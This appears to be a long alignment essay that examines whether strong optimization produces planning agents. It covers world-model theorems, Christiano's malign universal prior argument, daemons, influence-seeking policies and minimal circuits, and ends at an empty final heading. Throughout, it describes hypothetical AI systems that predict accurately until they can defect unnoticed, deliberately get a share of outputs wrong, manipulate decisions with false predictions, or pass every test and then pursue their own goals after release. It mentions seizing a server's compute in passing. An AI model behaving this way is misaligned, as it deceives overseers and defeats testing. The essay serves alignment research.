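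AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, avoids this problem because it receives a perfect simulator, the rules of the game. AI developers did not use AlphaZero's approach for the video games Dota and StarCraft, where no such simulator was available. The commenter thought that most of the optimization in those cases had happened in advance, during training. Even AlphaZero plays well without looking ahead, at about International Master level according to the reply, which is very good for a human but not superhuman. This figure came from memory, and it is unclear how much the network searches internally when the external search is switched off.

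The commenter went further and claimed that rules of thumb alone could reach any level of performance. Another reader gave a counterexample. A player starts with a random string and adds either "A" or "B" to it ten times. After each addition, a hash function scrambles the string, and the player wins if the final result starts with a 1. There are 1,024 possible sequences of choices, and a program that can compute the hash can try them until one wins. A rule of thumb seems useless here, because the scrambling destroys any pattern it could use. The commenter accepted this and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of "realistic".

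The hash game and the open grid are extreme cases. Looking ahead is nearly the only way to win the hash game, but it adds nothing in the open grid. Premise 3 requires the tasks in a real search to be more like the hash game than the open grid, and the general argument does not establish that they are.

### What a broadly competent program must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves something close to one step of the argument, that a program good at enough tasks must have a model of its world. The paper considers agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best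 possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the true probability is P, the estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an action works half the time, an agent that always does as well as possible on goals of depth 51 must have a model of that action with an error of at most 0.1. At depth 201, the error is at most 0.05. Longer tasks therefore require a more accurate model.

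The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. If a competent robot goes for the engineer, its choice tells us something about how likely the repair was to succeed. With enough such choices, we can work out each probability.

They also proved that an agent whose goals all concern only the next step need not have a model. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem from fully observed environments to partially observed ones.

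This supports the claim that broad competence requires knowledge of consequences. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses that knowledge to forecast. In the walled grid, for example, the complete set of 400 tables contains the whole map. Anyone can check for a wall to the east of a cell by looking up the first move from that cell towards its eastern neighbour. If the move is "east", there is no wall. Repeating this check for each cell and direction would reveal every wall, but the program that uses the tables only looks up moves.

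Whether a model holds this knowledge more compactly than a policy depends on the environment. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found many environments, some with only one continuous variable, where the best policy is far more complex than the rules by which the environment changes. Adding a simple planner to trained systems improved their results on simulated robot tasks. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the "Q-function", which gives the total future reward expected from each action in each state. They proved that in a broad class of environments, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can be small and still represent the rules, but must be exponentially large to represent the best Q-function.

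*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one class of environments, built from a famously hard logic puzzle, where the rules are simple but representing the best policy is as hard as solving the puzzle. A planner for these environments would be short, but it would still have to solve the puzzle every time it ran. The paper also describes classes where small networks can represent both the rules and the best policy, so a planner would have no clear advantage. Dong and colleagues suspect that many real environments have simple rules and complex policies. If this hypothesis is true, premise 3 is considerably stronger.

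### Listing actions and accepting goals

The disagreement comes partly from different ideas of what a planner does. One is that it lists possible actions, predicts the result of each, and picks the best. This is too slow for long plans. In the grid, for example, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 moves (4²⁰). If planning meant working through such a list, it would be reasonable to expect training to find a method that takes less compute.

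But the planner in the grid example examines at most 400 cells, because it never needs to examine a cell twice. johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that people don't plan by listing complete plans either. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first find a free hour in the calendar, then choose a shop near wherever they will be, and then think about getting the frozen food home. Each step rules out a huge number of plans without examining any of them. He defines general-purpose search by its input and output, as a process that takes any goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it.

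A procedure like this can call itself with new goals. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for a route to Sacramento and then one from Sacramento to Seattle. johnswentworth thinks this is a reason training would favour a procedure that accepts many goals over one with a single goal built in. He expects such a procedure only if the network can represent it and the training environment varies enough.

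Planners can also use rules of thumb. One way to get such a rule is to solve an easier version of the problem that ignores some of its constraints. Ignoring the walls of a maze leaves the straight-line distance to the goal, which is the rule that solved the open grid. This rule doesn't solve the walled grid, but a planner can use it to choose which cells to examine first. The same rule is useful for nearly any goal in the maze, so the planner doesn't need a new set of rules for every task. Finding rules of thumb in a trained network therefore would not show that it doesn't plan.

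A system can accept many goals without forecasting, however. The rule for the open grid accepts any of 400 goals, and its moves add up to a complete route, but it predicts nothing. The shopper never lists all the options, but still uses consequentialist reasoning when choosing a route home because the ice cream would otherwise melt.

### Planning in one domain and habit in another

A program might also plan for some tasks and rely on habit for others. Gillen and mattmacdermott discussed this possibility in an unfinished dialogue on the AI Alignment Forum. Both accepted that some work requires a degree of planning. An AI carrying out a six-month machine-learning project, for example, has to set objectives, break them down, test its ideas and revise its plans. They disagreed about how far that planning would extend.

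mattmacdermott argued that there is no single dial for consequentialism. A system could choose chess moves by looking ahead and choose jokes by repeating ones it has heard, with no regard to their effect. He also separated how much a system knows from how much of that knowledge it plans with. It might understand perfectly well how to break into a server and take over its processors, but never consider doing so when a project runs short of computing power, because its planning doesn't cover that kind of action.

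Gillen described a spectrum instead. At one end, a program repeats a memorized sequence of actions. At the other, it works backward from its goal each time it acts. Programs in between have memorized patterns, and the more abstract the patterns are, the less familiar the situations they can handle. He granted that less capable systems can have knowledge without planning, or the reverse, but thought that research-level ability would push a system towards the planning end.

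Gillen's reason was that research constantly requires noticing a gap in one's knowledge, finding a way to fill it, and using the answer in the plan. A system trained on thousands of projects would have to apply this pattern in thousands of settings. If the pattern worked only in familiar settings, the system couldn't produce results that no human had reached, which was the ability under discussion. It would therefore be odd for the pattern to fail when the missing item was more computing power. He claimed that in any truly new six-month project he could find more than ten steps that were further from the training data than a search for spare processors.

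Stored solutions are least useful when an obstacle is new, so this is a better argument for planning than a simple count of tasks. But the argument depends on what counts as "far" from the training data. Gillen acknowledged that "different" was not well defined, and at first thought that any measure of difference would have to reflect how training generalizes. He later decided that, given enough varied data, almost any reasonable training method would lead to the same conclusion.

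mattmacdermott had no refutation of the claim about distance, but he doubted that the details of the learner mattered so little. Some language models could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, couldn't name her son. Such a model would find it easier to plan around a fact in one direction than in the other. Gillen answered that the facts might be hard to retrieve, but the general procedure for looking for them would still run.

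mattmacdermott also pointed out that AI systems had often improved by storing more of their work in advance. A chess program with excellent learned evaluations may use the same look-ahead procedure as a much weaker program, and win because its evaluations are better. A highly capable system might likewise be a collection of habits that together behave like a planner. Gillen was content to call that planning, since he counted any algorithm as consequentialist if it reliably gets past obstacles it has never met. On this definition, his conclusion follows fairly directly from the assumption that the system can do original research, but it implies less about what happens inside. Under the narrower definition used for the convergence claim, the system would also have to choose its actions by forecasting their results.

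Gillen and mattmacdermott came closer to agreement on smaller points. Suppose that developers train a capable model to output "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah". mattmacdermott was more than 80% confident that it would usually learn a separate shortcut for this instead of planning how to say "blah". Gillen came to agree for a single word, but not for longer behaviour. He also agreed that training could give a system habits that don't serve its goal, such as a fondness for one researcher's style. But he expected planning to override many of these habits. For example, after months of work, the system might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and deliberately practise having them. To do this, it would have to plan about its own habits as well as its research, and mattmacdermott objected that planning may not extend that far.

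## Christiano's argument about searching for a good predictor

Christiano reached a similar conclusion without relying on varied tasks. In *Open question*, a short post from May 2018, he imagines searching for an algorithm that predicted well in the past and then using it to predict the future. The search might return a reasoner with aims of its own, which predicts well because it realizes that only good predictors survive. If conditions changed so that accuracy no longer served those aims, it might start giving whatever answers helped it, at its users' expense.

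Such a reasoner only has to match an honest predictor's score. The search scores only past predictions, so it can't distinguish an honest predictor from a reasoner that predicts accurately until it has an opportunity to gain by doing otherwise. When programs tie, the result depends on what else the search favours, which is the subject of premise 4.

Christiano didn't know whether this would be a real problem in practice. He was "pretty convinced" that it was one for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, and he had set out his reasons in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*

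### The universal prior

Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the sequence so far. Before seeing any data, it gives each program a weight of

2^(−L),

where L is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. These starting weights make up the universal prior. As the data arrive, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match, and the remaining programs vote on what comes next in proportion to their weights.

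Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs fit them. One is 20 bits long and alternates forever. The other is 26 bits long, alternates for six digits, and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight, so the method gives a probability of 64/65, or about 98%, that the next digit is 0. Both programs predicted all six digits correctly, so their weights differ only because of their lengths.

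Infinitely many programs fit any data, and no computer can carry out the full calculation. *Learning Universal Predictors* describes this as a significant barrier to using the method, which is why researchers have developed approximations.

A program's running time has no effect on its weight in the universal prior. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the prior therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which doesn't match our intuitive notion of simplicity. He proposed instead a measure based on the fastest way of computing the data. Christiano's argument depends on the fact that a short program can simulate a whole universe for billions of years before it prints its first digit and still have a high weight.

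### Reasoners inside short programs

Christiano imagines that we attach a camera to an AI, use the universal prior to predict the camera's output, and base economically important decisions on the predictions. The program we would like to find simulates our universe and reads off what the camera records. It has to specify the laws of physics, the camera's location in the universe, and how the camera turns light into bits. Christiano thought this program would be far shorter than anything existing compression methods could produce, but long enough that a different program might be shorter still.

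The rival program simulates another universe with very simple laws. Christiano guessed that a Turing machine with only two to four internal states could produce a universe rich enough for life. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later presentation of the argument, Mark Xu gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. These simple rules can produce very complicated patterns.

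If such a universe runs for long enough, life may appear in it, and some of that life may come to reason and spread. These reasoners arise from the universe's laws, just as we arose from ours, so the program doesn't have to describe them and they add almost nothing to its length. The program also needs a rule for which part of the universe to output, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals.

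The reasoners eventually work out their own physics and notice that a very short program could generate it. They conclude that what happens in their universe affects the universal prior. If somebody elsewhere uses that prior to make decisions, the reasoners could influence those decisions by controlling the program's output. They therefore work out the simplest ways anyone might read bits from their universe, and take control of the places where those bits would be read. Christiano thought this could take few resources, since it would involve only a few small regions.

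The consequentialists first have to predict correctly to gain influence. They look for situations in which someone uses the universal prior for an important decision, and favour those where the user's version of the prior gives the consequentialists' universe a lot of weight. They pick one of these situations at random and output what the user will observe, probably by simulating the user's world. After many correct predictions, they can make a wrong one when it would change a decision. For example, they might predict a disaster unless the AI follows certain instructions.

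Christiano's argument doesn't require every civilization to behave like this. If only one in a thousand does, this reduces the weight as much as making the program 10 bits longer would, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. He also suspected that some would keep predicting accurately forever, although he expected most to have an agenda.

He then argued that these programs would gain weight as data came in. Together, the reasoners try to match the mixture of data that important decision-makers see. Averaged over all those decision-makers, no other set of predictions can score better than that mixture. He thought it plausible that the reasoners' initial share, among programs that do anything interesting, was more than one in a million or one in a billion. Even a share of one in a billion is equivalent to a penalty of only about 30 extra bits of program length.

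Christiano's argument avoids some of the difficulties with the convergence claim. Solomonoff induction covers every program, so it satisfies premise 2, that the search can reach the reasoners. Its bias toward short programs can also favour the reasoners. But the program it finds is a simulation containing planners rather than a planner itself, which makes it very different from the trained networks that most people worry about.

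### Comparing the lengths

Whether the reasoners dominate the predictions depends on which program is shorter. The intended program needs U bits for our universe and C bits to pick out the camera. The rival needs V bits for the reasoners' universe, O bits for an output channel they control, D bits to allow for the chance that they never try, and T bits for their choice of this camera as the target. The rival's weight, divided by the intended program's, is

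2^((U + C) − (V + O + D + T)).

If the two universes are equally simple, U and V cancel. The reasoners then win if O + D + T is less than C.

T can be smaller than C because the reasoners care only about data that influence important decisions, while the intended program has to pick out the camera from every possible source of data, including the insides of stars and random dust clouds. In an online exchange about the argument, one participant gave an example in which only one sequence in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) is important. Ignoring the others would save the reasoners log₂(10¹⁵), or about 50 bits.

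Suppose that C is 120 bits, so that T is 70. If the output channel takes 40 bits and the decision to try takes 10, the rival program takes 40 + 10 + 70 = 120 bits, and the two programs have equal weight. If the channel takes 30 bits instead, the rival has about 1,000 times the intended program's weight. If it takes 50, the rival has about a thousandth of the intended program's weight.

Nobody has computed any of these numbers. We don't have a complete description of our physics, let alone the shortest one, and no general method can find the shortest program for given data. O and D depend on the behaviour of civilizations that nobody has observed. All the lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes each length by a limited amount, which barely affects the method's overall accuracy when there is enough data, but a few dozen bits could reverse the result here.

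### Can the reasoners control the output?

abramdemski's *Malign Prior Arguments*, on LessWrong, is an index of responses to the argument. Two of the earliest it lists, by X4vier and Vlad Mikulik, are from 2018.

X4vier objected that an output channel the reasoners could control would be unnatural, since most simple channels start printing at the beginning of time, long before life exists. Christiano replied that the camera is just as unnatural a source, because its data also start late and come from one obscure place. X4vier accepted this but pointed out that a shared handicap gives the reasoners no advantage. Christiano thought they had several advantages. They can choose whichever channel is least awkward. They can concentrate on important decisions without the program having to define "important". And they can infer from their universe's short description in a particular language that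 the users they can influence are those whose prior uses a similar language. Christiano called this the anthropic update.

X4vier also doubted that the effort was worthwhile, because the reasoners would have to simulate many universes to gain only a small influence shared with many competitors. Christiano answered that if few civilizations interfere, each gets a lot of influence, and if many do, the prior is already heavily manipulated. X4vier was persuaded, but this reply assumes that the influence is worth the resources for a civilization acting unopposed. If it isn't, no civilization has a reason to start. Christiano conceded that simulating exact history might take a lot of resources, in which case the prior could be harmless once it was updated on real data.

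Mikulik distinguished Christiano's claim from a weaker one, that for some sequences it may take fewer bits to specify a program containing a reasoner that decides to output the sequence than to specify the natural source. He found this plausible for some sequences but probably not for most, and he wasn't convinced that reasoners quite dominate the prior. Much of his doubt was about why the reasoners would put a lot of effort into influencing the true prior, since hardly anyone would ever use it to make decisions.

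A commenter on Mikulik's post argued that specifying when the program should begin reading could take a huge number of bits if the reasoners need a very long time to think first. The same commenter suggested that the program could instead watch one location for a short trigger sequence that is unlikely to occur naturally, and start reading when it appears. The reasoners could then take as long as they liked before producing the trigger.

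In another exchange, a reader argued that if predicting some data is widely useful, there should be a simple reason for this, and a program could use that reason directly without any reasoners. The reply was that a camera a robot relies on is more important than any other place on Earth, but no simpler.

In 2021, another critic questioned at greater length whether the reasoners could control the output. The critic assumed a Turing machine that works on some tapes and writes its output on a separate one, which has no effect on the simulated world. The inhabitants therefore can't see what they are writing. For every machine that writes a 1 in some circumstance, there is an equally simple one that writes a 0 instead. The critic described a machine with 10 states and 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". That gives 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, or about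 10³⁸, and the inhabitants have no evidence about which one applies.

The critic also thought that deviating would be suicidal. If the inhabitants believe that someone is running their universe because its output has been accurate, a deliberate error could end the simulation, so most of them would presumably vote against making one.

Christiano replied with a story about a civilization that spends a billion billion years on the problem. It guesses at many output rules and acts on all those that take relatively little effort, by running extreme physics experiments, building enormous structures or setting up vast numbers of cameras. Nearly all possible output rules would miss these signals, but nearly all would also miss any particular camera on Earth. Christiano was confident that far more rules would pick up a deliberate signal than would happen to record one ordinary camera. This seems the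 right comparison, but both fractions are tiny and nobody has measured them.

The civilization in the story could limit how much it gives up by making the attempt with only 1% probability, which loses about 7 bits. The critic objected that reasonable agents who care a little about a goal don't roll dice and, on a lucky roll, act as though nothing else mattered. Christiano answered that rolling dice is only one of the available strategies, so agents who choose the best one should do at least as well.

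The critic also put rough numbers on the steps:

| What the program has to include | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Reasoners emerge | 18 |
| The program hasn't started its output by then | 18 |
| They guess well about output they can control | 40 |
| They decide to imitate the data of important users | 15 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 |
| **Total with reasoners** | **96** |
| **A program that targets important users directly** | **30** |

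On these figures, the direct program is 66 bits shorter than the one with reasoners, so it has about 10²⁰ times the weight. But the critic was very unsure of the figures, and gave a range of 18 to 150 bits for guessing the output and 18 to 100 for the direct program. Adding up the lowest values for the reasoners gives 47 bits, well below the direct program's upper value of 100. Christiano also thought the direct program would be longer than the critic estimated, because describing a prior within its own language is harder than describing a simple universe in which life evolves.

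### Can the reasoners know what the prior predicts?

nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raised a different difficulty. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, so reasoners inside a program can't simulate someone who uses it. At best, they can simulate someone who uses an approximation. But a practical approximation would favour fast programs, since nobody wants to wait while a universe evolves life. The reasoners live in a program that is short but extremely slow. They could influence the exact prior, which nobody can use, but would have little influence over the approximations that people might use.

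Simulation causes a further problem. The user's approximation runs many programs, and the plan works only if one of them is the reasoners' own, so the reasoners are simulating a world that contains a copy of themselves. The copy always runs more slowly than the original because the computer also has to simulate everything around it. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the user reads the reasoners' output, that moment may be far in their own past. nostalgebraist acknowledged that they might reason about the user's future instead of simulating it, but thought this would be much harder.

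One commenter compared the reasoners to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and tailor its advice to that, without building a copy of the government. Chess programs also reason about an opponent who is reasoning about them. Some work quite well even if they assume that, beyond a certain depth, both players move at random.

nostalgebraist answered that small errors don't always have small effects. The layer of slowed air next to an aircraft's wing is very thin, but a calculation that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. Perhaps the gap between the exact prior and any approximation matters in the same way. The commenter agreed that this was the crux. He thought the approximation was probably good enough, but wasn't extremely confident.

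They also discussed reflective oracles, a mathematical device Christiano had worked on. It lets programs reason about one another without contradiction by giving some answers as probabilities. Another commenter suspected that any message sent would turn out to be noise. If a civilization sees a prediction of its next action and always does the opposite, the only consistent prediction is 50/50. The first commenter replied that other cases are less restrictive. If only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions are consistent with the prediction, it still conveys 99 bits. Nobody produced a formal model that settled the matter.

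A simpler way to approximate the prior is to run the first N programs for N steps each. On current computers, programs that simulate whole civilizations would never finish, so they would contribute nothing. With this approximation, the danger appears only when the predictor has vastly more computing power, enough to run programs in which reasoners have had time to evolve and plan.

### Wyeth's partial change of mind

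In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth writes that he had long thought the universal prior's conclusions were correct. On that view, if the prior gives a high probability to being inside somebody's simulation, perhaps we should too, and there is no attack to worry about. He changed his mind partly after conversations with Demski, Garrabrant and others at a conference.

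He was persuaded because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. Under the prior, the data could come from inside a star, so it takes extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to something that thinks. We would find that unsurprising, because anything that predicts our universe must be in it. Wyeth calls the predictor's world Predictoria and the manipulators' world Adversaria. Since Adversaria simulates only decision-makers, programs that describe it include much of this information without extra bits.

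Wyeth quotes a version of the length comparison by Wei Dai, in which both worlds have the same laws of physics, P. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest one that produces x when given y. The real Predictoria then takes

K(P) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions | P) + K(its location | the rest),

while a simulated one takes

K(P) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions | P) + K(the simulation's location | the rest).

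Dai argued that these are nearly equal, because the simulation technology comes from letting Adversaria develop and doesn't need a separate description. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations and each has about the same weight as the real world, together they far outweigh it. In the comments, Wyeth denied that a trillion simulations would multiply the weight by a trillion. Specifying one of a trillion simulations can take about 40 bits, which would cancel the gain.

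Wyeth also lists conditions that the argument depends on. Adversaria must have simple laws and evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, since a very late date can take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, have enough computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals with different goals. Predictoria must be computable and able to reason about Adversaria. Each time an important decision passes without interference, Adversaria loses some of its weight, though Wyeth expects this to happen slowly. He concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

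One of Wyeth's readers thought that the known limits on prediction errors might rule out the problem. Even if Solomonoff induction is restricted by caps on program length and running time, its total error over all predictions is at most about the length in bits of the best program it considers. Another reader replied that a manipulator could stay well within this limit. If the limit is 300 bits, a single prediction that gives the truth a probability of only 1% uses up about 7 of them, so a manipulator could make a few such errors at carefully chosen moments and still have excellent average accuracy.

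### Upstream and downstream daemons

Christiano attributed the problem with Solomonoff induction to "too much compute". In *Open question*, he suspected that daemons also arise in more realistic processes such as human evolution, "though in a different shape". The post's main question was whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could still contain a daemon.

Wei Dai replied in the comments that evolution seemed to have the opposite problem, too little compute. If evolution had given humans the single goal of having as many descendants as possible, our brains couldn't have worked out how to achieve it. Instead, we got simpler goals that used to lead to descendants, such as eating tasty food and making friends.

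Christiano agreed, and distinguished two kinds of daemon. If X is the result that the search selects for, an upstream daemon pursues something that tends to cause X in the situations where the search tested the daemon. Humans are upstream daemons of evolution, because wanting food and friends led to reproduction. A downstream daemon pursues something that X helps it get. Examples are the imagined predictor that wants to survive and predicts accurately so that nobody replaces it, and the reasoners inside the universal prior.

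The two kinds of daemon also differ in how much they have to understand. A downstream daemon has to know or guess what the search rewards, and reason from its own goal that it should do that. By contrast, someone who enjoys food doesn't need to know anything about evolution. Christiano acknowledged that real cases could be a complicated mixture of the two.

Christiano had usually thought of upstream daemons as much more likely but much easier to deal with. Developers can test an upstream daemon in a broad range of situations and look for places where its goal differs from theirs, since it has no reason to hide the difference. A downstream daemon has a reason to hide it and will look for the first chance to defect unnoticed, so a wider set of tests may just give it more occasions to behave well.

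Christiano was also optimistic because he thought that developers could keep retraining a system so that it never faced a very large change of circumstances, and that an AI roughly willing to accept correction would tend to become more willing. Dai worried that human overseers might themselves judge poorly in unfamiliar situations. He also pointed out that developers whose tests revealed a problem might not know how to fix it, and that less careful projects could overtake them in the meantime.

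Dai noticed that MIRI seemed far more concerned about upstream daemons, the only kind that Arbital's page discusses. Christiano thought that people usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. Without that change, he found it hard to see why anyone would be so pessimistic about testing in more situations. A commenter suggested how the change might happen. The search keeps a program because its goal happens to produce good results. The program then becomes capable enough to notice that the search selects for those results and would discard it for pursuing anything else. It produces them deliberately, passes every test, and acts on the same goal it had all along after release.

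A daemon might also pursue its own goals before release. Another commenter imagined that the best system without a daemon is 97% accurate, while a daemon could reach 99%. The daemon could deliver 98%, still beat every system without a daemon, and use the 1% of cases it deliberately got wrong for its own purposes. If several daemons competed, they might have to give up this margin to survive.

### Influence-seeking policies

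In March 2019, Christiano restated the worry without the universal prior or simulated universes. He argued that a search over policies that understand the world well enough may find some that seek influence. These policies would also score well, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. He added that they would probably be common, because many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the developers' intended goal is much more specific.

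One reader tested this against a well-known video of an AI trained on a boat-racing game. The AI's score rewarded it for picking up power-ups, so it kept collecting them and never finished the race. If the AI wanted to keep collecting power-ups forever, it should have finished the race so that its developers would trust it and leave the game running. An obvious explanation for why it didn't is that its model of the world didn't include any developers. The reader thought that adding them wouldn't change much, because a policy that scores well by collecting power-ups inside a simulated game gains nothing by manipulating people, unless its model of the game is badly wrong.

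Christiano replied that he was mainly worried about influence-seeking emerging inside the system through selection, starting from random variation. He was less worried that developers would specify a goal and the system would discover that influence was the best way to achieve it. The boat's behaviour is therefore weak evidence against him, since it comes from a policy that understood nothing beyond the game.

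The restatement applies to ordinary training, so it is more relevant to real systems than the 2016 argument, but unlike that argument, it doesn't try to compare weights. Many goals may lead to influence-seeking, but the result depends on how likely the search is to find policies with those goals. If nine out of ten policies that score well seek influence, but the search is 100 times more likely to find each of the others, it will return an influence-seeker only about 8% of the time.

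## Whether the smallest program would leave the reasoner out

When an honest predictor and a scheming one get the same score, the search's other selection criteria determine which one it returns. Solomonoff induction favors short programs regardless of how long they run, and Christiano thought this was why it could produce consequentialist reasoners. In *Open question*, he asked whether a search that selects only for doing little computation would also produce them, and he suspected it would not.

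He put the question in terms of Boolean circuits, which are made of logic gates that each turn one or two bits into a new bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Signals never loop back, so repeating a step 400 times takes 400 copies of its gates. The planner in the walled grid had a short description but a long running time, and as a circuit it would need gates for every cell it might examine. The minimal circuit for a problem is therefore the one that does the least total computation, and it may be very different from the program with the shortest description.

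### The question made exact

Christiano's example was a circuit that predicts his own behaviour to some level of accuracy. Could the smallest such circuit be a daemon?

The comments on the post contain a formal version. Let the inputs be strings of n bits and the outputs strings of m bits. Fix a distribution D, which gives the probability of each input, and a function R, which gives every pair of input and output a score between −1 and 1. A circuit C solves the problem if its expected score is at least zero:

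E[R(x, C(x))] ≥ 0, with x drawn from D.

The question is whether the circuit with the fewest gates that meets this condition can be a daemon.

Even with the threshold fixed at zero, we can set any standard we like by choosing R. If a correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, a circuit passes if it is right half the time. If a correct prediction scores 1/9 and a wrong one still scores −1, the circuit must be right 90% of the time, since 0.9 × 1/9 − 0.1 = 0.

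One reader suggested trying the question on a problem unrelated to agents, such as finding the next prime after a whole number from a huge range. The reader also asked whether we could assume that R never gives a passing score to a catastrophic output. The reply was that keeping C from being "evil" would take a "very hard-to-state assumption" about R and D. So even a proof that minimal circuits contain no daemons wouldn't show that their outputs are safe.

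The standard also has to be demanding enough for the question to be interesting. Another commenter pointed out that the smallest circuit that correctly predicts one day's weather is a constant. It contains no daemon, but it is useless because it predicts nothing about the next day.

### Writing in "yes"

Suppose a circuit contains a daemon that predicts well because doing so serves its own goal. The daemon has to work out whether it should predict well. Christiano's intuition was that we could replace this reasoning with a fixed "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and would predict just as well, so the original can't have been the smallest. The new circuit would also be unable to decide later to stop predicting well.

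The argument is sound for one simple kind of circuit. Suppose a single wire carries the answer, and the answer is "yes" for every input that can occur under D. Replacing the gate that feeds this wire with a fixed "yes" removes at least one gate and changes none of the scored outputs, so a minimal circuit can't have such a wire.

But a daemon need not have such a wire. Its decision to predict well might be spread over thousands of gates that also do the predicting. For example, it might use the same gates to forecast people's behaviour and to work out what they will do to a bad predictor. Removing the motive might then save no gates, or even require extra ones to replace what the shared gates did.

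The argument may also rule out reasoners with harmless goals. One commenter imagined a process whose only goal is to predict accurately with as little computation as possible. The same reasoning suggests removing that goal too and keeping only the calculations. If so, the argument is about whether a minimal circuit would contain explicit motives of any kind, not only harmful ones.

Another commenter described a bias that adds no gates. A small program solves the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, by trying every route. A daemon that wants the salesman to visit a particular city first could make the program try routes starting with that city before the others. When several routes are equally short, the program will sometimes return the one the daemon prefers. Selection for size can't remove this bias if every search order takes the same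 number of gates. However, the finished program only searches in an order that suits the daemon, and doesn't reason about the daemon's goal.

### Why a proof is difficult

Christiano thought the most serious difficulty was that nobody had a clear definition of "daemon" or "optimization". He expected better definitions to come from working on the problem, and was happy to choose definitions that made a theorem provable.

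The natural way to prove the result would be to give a procedure that turns any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. Christiano argued that no efficient procedure could do this, because the daemon might be cryptographically obfuscated. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can feasibly work out how it produces them. An efficient procedure therefore couldn't find the daemon's reasoning to remove it, which rules out most of the obvious strategies for a proof.

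A commenter objected that the procedure needn't be efficient, since the question is only whether a smaller circuit exists. This is correct, so a proof needn't show how to find the smaller circuit. Trying every smaller circuit would eventually settle any particular case, but it gives no general reason to expect success. Another commenter asked whether every obfuscated circuit has a plain counterpart that is no larger. If it does, a proof could consider only the plain circuits.

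Christiano would also have been satisfied with less than a proof. Someone could state the general argument for worrying about daemons precisely, then show that it doesn't apply to minimal circuits. Minimal circuits might still contain daemons, but there would be no known reason to expect them.

### What the daemon knows

Christiano's second version of the intuition was that if the daemon solves the problem, some part of it does the necessary calculation, and that part is a smaller circuit inside the larger one. He credited Jessica Taylor with exploring this idea in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, where an agent simulates aliens and asks them for a rocket design.

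Taylor found it odd that the agent expects to design a better rocket by thinking about aliens who think about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly. In her toy model, the rocket is a string that must pass a hash-function test, and only the aliens know strings that pass. The first bit of a string determines whether it is treacherous. She assumed that the agent and the aliens both follow causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it would cause.

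The minimal circuit for this puzzle has no aliens in it. Once a working string exists, a circuit can print it with almost no computation, and the difficulty of finding the string does not affect the circuit's size. Christiano therefore called the minimal circuit an easy version of Taylor's problem, in which any way of getting the knowledge out of the daemon counts, even one that nobody could discover.

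The circuit that prints a treacherous string is no larger than the one that prints a harmless string, so selecting the smallest circuit removes the aliens but still leaves an even chance of getting the rocket they wanted.

The puzzle is also an unusually easy case for leaving the reasoner out, because it has a single fixed answer. If the puzzle changed with each input, the circuit would have to store every answer or contain some way of finding them. Taylor thought it might be possible to design an algorithm that learns every fact its own parts work out, so that no subagent would know anything the whole didn't. The main obstacle would be facts that an agent can learn most efficiently by simulating agents with other values, but can't extract directly from those agents. She noted that the existence of such facts would be an interesting failure of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost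 any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

She also gave a less exotic example. A logical inductor, an algorithm MIRI's researchers developed to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, combines bets from many simple trading programs. Some of these programs contain information about a computation before the inductor's probabilities reflect it, and the inductor can get that information only through their trades.

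A commenter compared an exact method that takes about 2ⁿ steps with an opaque approximation that takes about n². For n = 50, the exact method takes roughly 10¹⁵ steps and the approximation 2,500. The agent might trust the fast method while knowing that it has a small bias of unknown direction. Getting the same information without the fast method might take as long as running the exact one. If the same holds for circuits, a daemon-free circuit would exist but be larger than the one with the daemon, and Christiano's intuition would be wrong.

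### Paying for defence

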